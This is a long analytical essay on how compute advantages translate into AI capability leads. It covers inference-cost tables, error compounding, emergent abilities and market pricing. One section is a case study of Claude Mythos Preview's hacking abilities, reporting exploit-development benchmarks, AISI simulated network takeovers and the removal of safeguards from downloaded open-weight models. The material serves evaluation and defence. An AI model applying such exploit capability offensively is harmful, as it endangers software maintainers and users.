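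For the leader's cost, take $0.82 per task, which is what GPT-6 Astra cost at low effort in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The follower's cost is the same amount times the inference multiplier k. Its cheaper training run saved $90 million, and that saving covers the extra cost of

number of answers = $90 million / ((k − 1) × $0.82)

| Inference multiplier | Cost per answer | Cost of a million answers | Answers before the saving is gone |
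|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (the leader) | $0.82 | $0.82 million | – |
| 5x | $4.10 | $4.1 million | 27 million |
| 15x | $12.30 | $12.3 million | 7.8 million |
| 32x | $26.24 | $26.2 million | 3.5 million |
| 100x | $82.00 | $82 million | 1.1 million |

The 5x row is roughly what Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply if the follower's model is smaller and uses less compute per token. The 15x row uses Jones's rate, the 32x row uses Ord's, and the 100x row uses the upper end of Epoch AI's 2023 range.

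A company that can spend $10 million on training and has kept the other $90 million can afford a million answers in every row. But a popular product handles far more. At 15x, 100 million tasks a day would cost the follower $1.23 billion daily, against $82 million for the leader. Matching the leader is so expensive at that scale that it is realistic only when answers are few and valuable. A research group with 10,000 hard problems would pay $123,000 instead of $8,200, which is still little compared with the salaries of the people who set the problems.

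Many followers have a small training budget because they can't get chips, so they have no $90 million saving to spend on inference. For them the number of chips matters more than the price. A follower with a tenth of the leader's inference chips that uses 15 times the compute per answer can produce only one answer of that quality for every 150 the leader produces. Each answer can also take longer. Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task at low effort, and generating 15 times as many tokens at the same speed would take over 45 minutes. Running several attempts in parallel avoids the wait, but then the follower needs a way to pick the best one.

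The example also favors the follower because the leader used its lowest setting. At max effort, Astra cost $3.26 per task. Matching its performance at 15x would cost $48.90 per task, and the follower's model would have to make good use of 15 times as many tokens as Astra uses at that setting. The follower's scores would probably level off long before that.

The penalty on any particular task doesn't last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, a 15-fold penalty would disappear in 14 to 20 months, provided that the follower's own models keep up with the trend. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median 73-fold fall per year on the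 Artificial Analysis index, which would shorten this to under eight months, but the estimates vary enormously with the score chosen.

Using more inference compute is thus mainly a way for a follower to avoid waiting. With effective compute growing 15x a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about ten months behind. On tasks where extra inference compute can substitute for training compute, the follower can match the leader's current capability now, but only in small quantities.

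### Why a single compute ratio is ambiguous

"Ten times the compute" could refer to pretraining, reinforcement learning or the compute available for each answer, and at Ord's rates these are worth very different amounts. Even a ratio of total compute doesn't determine how much is available for each answer. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's inference chips but serves 100 times as many users. The follower then has ten times as much inference compute per user. If the leader also has ten times the training compute, the follower's extra inference compute makes up for most of that difference, leaving the follower with an effective disadvantage of 1.4 to 1 at Jones's rate or 2.2 to 1 at Ord's. If both had the same number of users, the leader would be ahead in both training compute and inference compute per user.

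The hardware adds to the ambiguity. Nvidia's H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of its H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, but the H20's high memory bandwidth suits it to inference. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued for restricting the H20 because reasoning models had made inference matter for capability. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If one side began with 10 times the other's capacity on both measures and followed both trends, while the other side grew 2.6-fold on both, the ratio after a year would still be 10 for computing capacity but almost 18 for running agents.

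Training compute alone doesn't determine what a model costs to run either. The same 10²⁵ FLOP can produce a large model or a smaller one trained on more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates that the best choice for developers who plan to sample many answers per question is consistently a small model trained on far more text than Chinchilla recommends. Developers have moved in that direction. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have shrunk by about 40% a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

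The purpose of the inference also matters. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes compute spent on answers for outside users from compute spent inside the lab as part of training. A compute-intensive answer to a customer is used once, but if the lab trains its next model on a million such answers, that model may produce similar ones with less compute. A leader with spare inference compute can therefore use some of it to gain an advantage in training.

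A fair comparison of two models has to fix the inference budget or give results at several budgets. On a hypothetical test, both models gain 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, the slope Ord describes as common. The follower needs 15 times the leader's budget to reach the same score, and its scores level off at 65%, compared with 90% for the leader.

| Budget per answer | Leader | Follower |
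|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 15% |
| $10 | 80% | 45% |
| $100 | 90% | 65% |

At equal budgets, the leader is 25 to 35 points ahead. Comparing the follower at $100 with the leader at $1 would make the follower seem 15 points better. The follower can match the leader's $1 result by spending $15, but it can't match the leader's $10 result at any budget.

Comparing models at their highest settings can still miss differences in efficiency. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at max effort on the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra used 27,000 tokens and cost $3.26 per task, compared with 78,000 tokens and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. This difference would show up as a capability gap at any fixed budget below Fable 5.1's maximum.

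The budget should also be measured in a unit that fits the question. Dollars work for a customer choosing between two products, though prices include profits and subsidies. Operations or chip-hours are more informative for a country short of chips, and the time to an answer may matter most in a cyberattack or a race to publish.

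## Capability thresholds: the case of Claude Mythos

Models fail some long or difficult tasks almost every time until they reach a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold. If the threshold lies between two developers' models, a small advantage in compute can make a large practical difference. A lead measured in points or months doesn't show whether the leader can do something that the follower can't do at all.

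Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer it to the general public, because it was so good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

### Mythos Preview and its predecessor

A vulnerability is a flaw that leaves software open to attack, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months earlier.

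| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Simulated company network: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| Same network: complete attacks in 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits for 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: exploits with full code execution for 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| Firefox browser: working exploits | 2 | 181 |

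The CyberGym scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the Firefox results, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the ExploitGym and ExploitBench results. Anthropic employees wrote both papers, but university researchers led the development of both exploit benchmarks, and the ExploitBench team checked Anthropic's results.

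The network test is fully independent. Britain's AISI built the simulated network and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no earlier model had completed the attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

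On CyberGym, Mythos Preview looks like an ordinary improvement on a good model. But on the tests that required a complete attack or a working exploit, Mythos Preview succeeded fairly often, while Opus 4.6 almost always failed.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model develops exploits. Epoch AI found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws.

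### What changed for defenders

Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos Preview and other frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

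Some of this increase probably came from the extra spending. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly saves human reviewers time by judging severity better and raising fewer false alarms.

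Carlini and colleagues reported that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Because repairs took longer than discovery, defenders needed to know how soon other developers would have a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the time by which open-weight models lag the frontier as time for defenders to prepare, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

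### How long other developers took

OpenAI seemed to catch up within a month. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

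But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that the version Glasswing partners received completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 now completed it in 3 of 10. The Glasswing version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network. On the Epoch AI index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend, so it was still about four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

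Moonshot released Kimi K3 exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed the network attack once in 10 attempts. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then, the best of them in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 built no full exploits on ExploitBench, so it reached only one of the two thresholds within about three months of Mythos Preview.

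Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for anyone to download in November. It roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three newer and better-protected networks built by AISI. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better at exploits than Mythos Preview, so a model roughly at Mythos Preview's April level became downloadable after about seven months. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that this would take 6 to 12 months. But AISI's comparison doesn't include ExploitBench, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be further behind at developing exploits.

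These delays are close to the usual lag of Chinese and open-weight models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier's scores from six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview's jump in capability did not make other developers unusually slow to follow.

### How errors add up over a long task

Smooth improvement can produce large jumps on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails each one with probability e, and a single failure ruins the whole task. Then

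chance of success = (1 − e)ⁿ

A model that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.5% reliable completes it 61% of the time. On a 500-step task, the first model succeeds less than 1% of the time and the second 8%. A test of single steps would show a difference of half a percentage point, and most people would call the models equally good.

The formula also gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen success rate q:

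n ≈ −ln(q) / e

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes a 69-step task half the time and a 22-step task 80% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles both lengths. Going from 99% to 99.5% reliability therefore doubles the length, just as going from 98% to 99% does, although it adds only half as many percentage points.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this relationship and uses it to explain how progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling. It also tests the two assumptions behind the relationship: that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that models never correct them.

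The test was deliberately simple and required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% to produce that result, much higher than the rate on the first turn. Errors became more frequent as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues then inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns and found that the models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

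Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, built on it, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the formula holds, GPT-5's error rate was about a fifth of Claude's. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5 would make errors on 0.03% of steps and Claude on 0.16%, a difference too small for most tests to detect.

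Both assumptions can fail, with opposite effects. If mistakes lead to more mistakes, the weaker model falls further behind on long tasks than the formula predicts. If models correct their mistakes, long tasks are less of an obstacle and the threshold is less sharp.

### Applying the formula to Mythos Preview

The formula can also show how much more reliable Mythos Preview would have to be than Opus 4.6 to explain its scores. If every task in a test had the same number of steps, −ln(score) would be proportional to the error rate. On CyberGym, −ln(score) is 0.40 for Opus 4.6 and 0.19 for Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.6 would make errors 2.1 times as often. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 scores 1.7% and Mythos Preview scores 17.5%, so it would make errors 2.3 times as often as Mythos Preview.

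So an error rate cut roughly in half can explain both a modest gain on the easier test and a tenfold gain on the harder one. But the two ratios agree only roughly. Epoch AI uses a later CyberGym score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which lowers the CyberGym ratio to 1.6. It also estimates that only about 65% of the ExploitGym flaws can be exploited, which raises the ExploitGym ratio to 2.8. Real tasks also differ in length.

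Opus 4.6 could have scored zero on ExploitBench even if Mythos Preview had no new kind of ability. Each model had six attempts per flaw, so Mythos Preview would solve 21 of 41 flaws if it succeeded in 11% of attempts. A model with 2.3 times the error rate would succeed in about 0.6% of attempts and solve only one or two flaws, so Opus 4.6 could have solved none by bad luck. However, Cheng and colleagues report that only Mythos Preview could reliably pass one stage of these tasks, so its advantage may have been concentrated in a few difficult steps.

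Because errors add up over a task, success rates rise steeply as models improve, but the rise still takes time. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, going from 1% to 50% success on a given task would take about 13 months. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 would take five to six months, but Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6. The jump between the two models therefore required some unusually fast progress as well as a steep curve.

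AISI can't measure how fast, because the test was too easy to show the model's limit. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt.

### From compute to task length

Whitfill and colleagues' finding that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long is a power law:

time horizon = constant × compute^0.45

Tripling compute makes the horizon 1.6 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.7 times the compute. If each step takes a human about the same time, doubling the horizon requires halving the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore also takes 4.7 times the compute, or about seven months of progress when effective compute grows 15x a year.

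This links a compute ratio R directly to success rates. If the leader completes a task with probability q, then

follower's success rate = q^(R^0.45)

At a ratio of 4.7, the follower's success rate is the square of the leader's.

| Leader's success rate | Follower with a third of the compute | Follower with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% |
| 90% | 84% | 74% |
| 50% | 32% | 14% |
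| 10% | 2.3% | 0.15% |

A tenfold compute advantage hardly matters on a task that the leader has mastered. The gap in success rates, measured in percentage points, is widest when the leader succeeds a little more than half of the time. On tasks where the leader succeeds only 10% of the time, it succeeds 66 times as often as the follower. If results are easy to check and each makes 20 attempts, the leader has an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 3% for the follower.

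The exponent of 0.45 comes from software tasks and two families of fairly small models. A different exponent would change the figures but not the pattern.

### The unknown compute behind the jump

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the jump came from compute. The system card's account of Mythos Preview's training gives no compute figure. Anthropic's chief architect later said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which leaves open whether Mythos Preview was one of them.

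At 15x annual growth in effective compute, a seven-month lead over the trend corresponds to a fivefold increase. The 90% interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to a factor of 2 to 19. A larger training run, better methods or both could account for the lead, and the public test results can't distinguish between these explanations.

On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on which earlier model marks the start of the faster period. Anthropic warns that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It interviewed the staff involved and attributes the advances to human research, done without much help from AI. It has not published the details, which it describes as research-sensitive.

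The wider frontier may not have sped up as much. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam, who found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend across all developers. Anthropic could have been catching up in some areas while moving ahead in hacking.

Mythos Preview is good evidence that a capability threshold exists, but we can't infer from it what compute ratio a developer needs to cross one first. If better methods explain most of the jump, a rival with the same compute but without those methods could have failed to cross the threshold.

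### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in capability long before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

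Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the jump. An arithmetic answer usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time gets a five-digit answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same models' scores improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely.

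This is the same mathematics as the error rate per step, and AISI's network test supports both sides of the argument. The early version of Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, and it completed three full attacks where Opus 4.6 completed none. A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring is still real when the task itself is all or nothing. Complete attacks are what matter to the owner of the network, because an attacker who completes half the steps may get nothing.

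Later work found jumps that a change of scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the test scores of models of several sizes, trained on the same data, at the same pretraining loss. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, models of every size did no better than chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. The same threshold appeared on multiple-choice tests when the researchers allowed partial credit by scoring the probabilities that the models gave to each option.

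Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the early examples, but their argument doesn't rule out thresholds. It suggests that developers can anticipate some of them by measuring partial progress. Opus 4.6 could already complete half the steps of a network attack, but a laboratory that tracked only complete attacks would have had no warning before Mythos Preview.

Predicting which skill will cross a threshold next is harder. Anthropic did not specifically train Mythos Preview to develop exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip calls the result a dangerous threshold effect.

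### What a threshold does to a lead

A threshold doesn't change how many months the follower is behind. If task length doubles every 4.7 months for both leader and follower, a follower seven months behind always has about 2.8 times the leader's error rate, which happens to match the right-hand column of the table above. The lag is the same in every row, but the follower can do nearly everything the leader can in the first row and almost nothing in the last.

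Which row applies depends on the task and the date. In late 2025 AISI found open-weight models a similar number of months behind closed models in hacking, but neither group could complete its simulated network attack, so a seven-month lead gave its holder no exclusive ability of that kind. From April 2026, a lead of the same length gave a few organisations time to use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws while most attackers had nothing comparable. That advantage was largely gone once Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download in November, even though the best closed models were still months ahead.

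A forecast of a six-month lead is therefore incomplete without a list of the abilities likely to appear in those six months. Any advantage from getting them first depends on how quickly people can act. Glasswing's partners, for example, had until November to patch most of the flaws they had found.

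## Whether small capability margins have limited value

Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so tripling compute makes a model only somewhat better. The common conclusion that such an advantage is worth little also assumes that extra capability doesn't become more valuable as models improve, and that the reward for a model depends on how good it is, regardless of whether a rival has a better one. Either assumption can fail even if the logarithmic curve holds exactly.

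### Why the loss gap widens and then closes

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the most detailed case that compute advantages fade. It compares two developers who both start with $1,000 for training. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make training 2.8 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9x a year on the fixed budget and 14x a year on the growing one.

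Loss follows the Chinchilla power law, and $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, which gives a reducible loss of 0.85. After t years,

loss gap = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms in the brackets start at 1, so the gap starts at zero. It widens at first because the bigger spender's loss falls faster. But that developer soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the other still has plenty and keeps benefiting from shared progress. The gap is widest when both losses are falling at the same speed:

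years to the peak = ln(ln(14) / ln(3.9)) / (0.155 × ln(3.6)) ≈ 3.3

| Years | Spending ratio | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Loss gap | Look-back lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | over 300,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | over 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

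The last row only shows the shape of the curve, since the leader would by then be spending about as much as the whole world economy produces today. By year ten, the loss gap has already fallen to less than half its peak, but the look-back lead keeps growing throughout. After ten years, the low-budget model is as good as the leader's was almost five years earlier.

The date of the peak depends on the exponent. With the 0.057 from an older scaling study, it comes after nine or ten years.

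Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of the two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the loss gap, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak, 30 in year ten and roughly 220 in year twenty. They take this rise as a sign that the models are becoming hard to tell apart. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, though a human reader would need far more text than an ideal judge.

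People who only use models catch up faster than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed price per token buys access to a model nine times as large each year. Because the optimal training compute for a model rises with the square of its size, the user's effective compute grows much faster than 14x a year, until the user can afford the best available model.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price by 2025. The gap between these cheaper models and the best ones was widest in 2023 and 2024, earlier than the training calculation predicts. When Gundlach and colleagues compared open models by number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive. MMLU-Pro is also a weak test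 of the theory because its scores have a ceiling.

Gundlach and colleagues limit the argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning, and they think the gap between rivals in competitive games may keep growing.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows that the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero on some measures, which it calls "meek", but not on others, which it calls "mighty".

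Every bounded measure is meek. If a score never falls as compute grows and can't exceed some ceiling, both developers' scores approach the same limit as long as their effective compute keeps growing, although one gets close sooner.

For unbounded measures, the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose again that effective compute grows 14x a year for the leader and 3.9x for the follower. If capability equals ln(compute), the gap after t years is

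t × ln(14) − t × ln(3.9) ≈ 1.3t

which grows forever. If capability equals ln(ln(compute)), the gap settles at ln(ln(14) / ln(3.9)), or about 0.66. To converge, an unbounded measure has to grow even more slowly than that. (The proof requires that growth be regular, so that the slope against log log compute eventually only rises or only falls.) This is an extremely slow rate. Going from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP raises ln(ln(compute)) by just 0.69.

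If capability rises in a straight line with log compute, as it roughly does on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the leader and its followers don't converge in capability. On the imaginary scale where tenfold compute adds 10 points, the leader would pull ahead by another 5.5 points every year.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that the compute ratio keeps growing. Many comparisons between the United States and China assume a roughly constant ratio, which gives milder results.

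| How the measure grows | Gap at a constant compute ratio | Gap if the compute ratio keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling (percent correct) | Closes | Closes |
| With log log compute | Closes | Becomes constant |
| With log compute (capability index) | Stays constant | Widens |
| As a power of compute (time horizon in hours) | Widens | Widens |

The same models can appear in both the first and the last row. Fogelson and colleagues show this with METR's data on software tasks. They assume that the leader's 50% time horizon doubles every seven months, and that a model can do tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon with 80% success. A developer on a fixed budget starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then follows the same path at 55% of the leader's speed. The table uses their constants, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast.

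| March of | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget time horizon | Leader's success on a 4-hour task | Fixed-budget success on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 24% | 11% |
| 2027 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 71% | 28% |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 2035 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

On the four-hour task, the gap rises to 43 points in 2027 and falls to 3 points by 2035. Over the same eight years, the gap in time horizon grows from 10 hours to over 70 years of full-time work.

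The relevant column depends on the user. An engineer who checks a coding agent's work every four hours will eventually see little difference between the two models, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will see a bigger difference every year.

Reliability can also support either view of whether small margins matter. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the error rate can keep falling tenfold without limit, as it does when accuracy rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. For a bank that uses a model to process a million payments a day, that rise would cut daily errors from 1,000 to 100, so a gain of 0.09 percentage points may be worth a lot to it.

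Fogelson and colleagues explain time horizons by the error rate per step, which they approximate by the reducible loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because at their growth rates the 90-fold increase in compute needed to halve the reducible loss would take 22 months, yet time horizons have doubled every seven months. The classification still holds, since time horizon would have no ceiling at either speed.

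In chess, extra strength clearly has limited value for beating humans. A cheap smartphone can now beat any world champion, so nobody needs a supercomputer to do it. Extra strength still wins games against other chess programs, though.

### What another unit of capability is worth

Even when compute adds capability logarithmically, it may add value much faster. Suppose that every 3 points on the imaginary scale doubled a model's value. Since doubling compute adds 3 points, value would then rise in proportion to compute, and a model with three times the compute would be three times as valuable. If it took 10 points to double the value, the model with three times the compute would be 39% more valuable.

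*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, gives one way to estimate the value of a small capability margin. It treats the economy's work as a large set of tasks, of which computers can already do 10%. That share stays at 10% until effective training compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP.

With GATE's default settings, going from 10% to 100% of tasks automated takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A tenfold increase therefore automates another 15% of all tasks, and a threefold increase another 7%. The effective compute needed to automate all tasks is very uncertain. Across GATE's range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a tenfold increase automates another 11% to 22% of tasks.

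So far this is an ordinary logarithmic return. But GATE also assumes that tasks depend on each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so the tasks that only people can do hold back total output. As AI takes over more tasks, human workers move to the ones that remain, and each further step leaves them with fewer to cover. If AI labour is plentiful in the automated tasks and the stock of buildings and machines is fixed, GATE's equations make output proportional to

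(share of tasks not yet automated)^(−1.65)

The next table applies this to two economies that differ only in the training compute behind their best models.

| Tasks the follower has automated | Leader's extra output with 3x the compute | Leader's extra output with 10x the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 36% |
| 40% | 24% | 62% |
| 80% | 110% | over 900% |

Each column describes the same gain in capability, but the gain is worth far more when little human work is left. GATE assumes that more training compute automates nothing below the threshold, so a gain there has no value.

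GATE models one world economy under a single planner, so applying its equations to two rivals goes beyond what Epoch AI built it for. It also leaves out new kinds of work and any effect of AI on scientific progress outside computing. The numbers in the table are therefore rough, but the pattern is more robust because it follows from the assumption that human tasks are a bottleneck, which makes automating the last of them matter most.

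### What customers pay for better models

Customers already pay much more for the best models. Vercel, a US software company, runs a gateway that passes requests from business applications to AI models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 30% of the gateway's tokens in July but 65% of the spending, because its average price per token was 4.4 times that of all other developers. Four open-weight developers, all Chinese, had 36% of the tokens and 8.6% of the spending. Their tokens therefore cost about a sixth as much as everyone else's, although the best open-weight models had been only about four months behind the frontier earlier in the year.

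Nagle and Yue (2025) found an earlier case of this pattern on OpenRouter, a similar service, where closed models handled 80% of the tokens at about six times the price of open models. That gave closed models nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan.

Measured capability explains only part of the premium. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet never got more than 30% of the tokens. Customers may be paying for abilities that benchmarks miss, or for trust, support and data security. Difficulty switching models is a less likely reason on these platforms, since a customer on Vercel's gateway can change models by editing one line of code.

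The premium also varies by task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people choose much weaker ones for role-play and translation. In coding on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens, but Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending. Extra capability has a high value in some coding work and almost none in routine translation.

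Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 suggest that a modest improvement can bring a follower close enough to the leaders to enter a market where customers pay well. Open-weight models had gained volume for months without earning much. After these two models, both built for long tasks, came out in June and July 2026, the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in a month, even though customers paid over eleven times DeepSeek's price per token for them. One would expect this if value rises steeply around a threshold.

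These figures come from two platforms where users can switch between models unusually easily, and Vercel calculates spending from list prices. They are good evidence that developers can charge a high price for a small capability margin. They don't show how much of that price is profit, since better models may also cost more to run.

### Rewards for being the best

Sometimes only rank matters, as in Fogelson and colleagues' example of a government contract that goes to whichever model scores highest. On a bounded test, the gap between two developers may shrink to a tiny fraction of a point, but the developer with more compute still wins the whole contract every time. Their classification of measures can't cover this case because the reward depends on the capabilities of both developers.

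The better-funded developer doesn't always have the better model. A lab with three times its rival's compute has the better model about 70% of the time, based on figures from Mertens and colleagues, and a Hex player with the same advantage wins 80% of games. If the winner takes the whole reward, the side with more compute can expect 2.3 to 4 times as much as its rival, which is roughly what it would get if rewards were proportional to compute.

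The logarithm seems to disappear here because the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. When the rating rises with the logarithm of compute, the odds of winning rise as a power of compute. In Hex, tenfold training compute added 500 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18.

A small capability margin matters more when the two sides compete many times. A side that wins 55% of single rounds wins a best-of-101 series about 84% of the time. This could apply to financial trading or electronic warfare, where the same systems compete repeatedly, provided that luck in one round doesn't carry over to the next.

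The market for AI models as a whole doesn't work like this. According to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. No model was the first choice for every use, so several developers can earn a lot of revenue by being best at something, but none has kept the top position for long.

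### Ten times as many AI workers

A compute advantage also has value when it brings no capability margin. In April 2025, Lennart Heim, who worked on compute at the research organisation RAND, predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would match American ones that year. He argued that this would matter less than people thought, and compared the situation to manufacturing, where a country with few production lines can still build one flagship product but can't make many.

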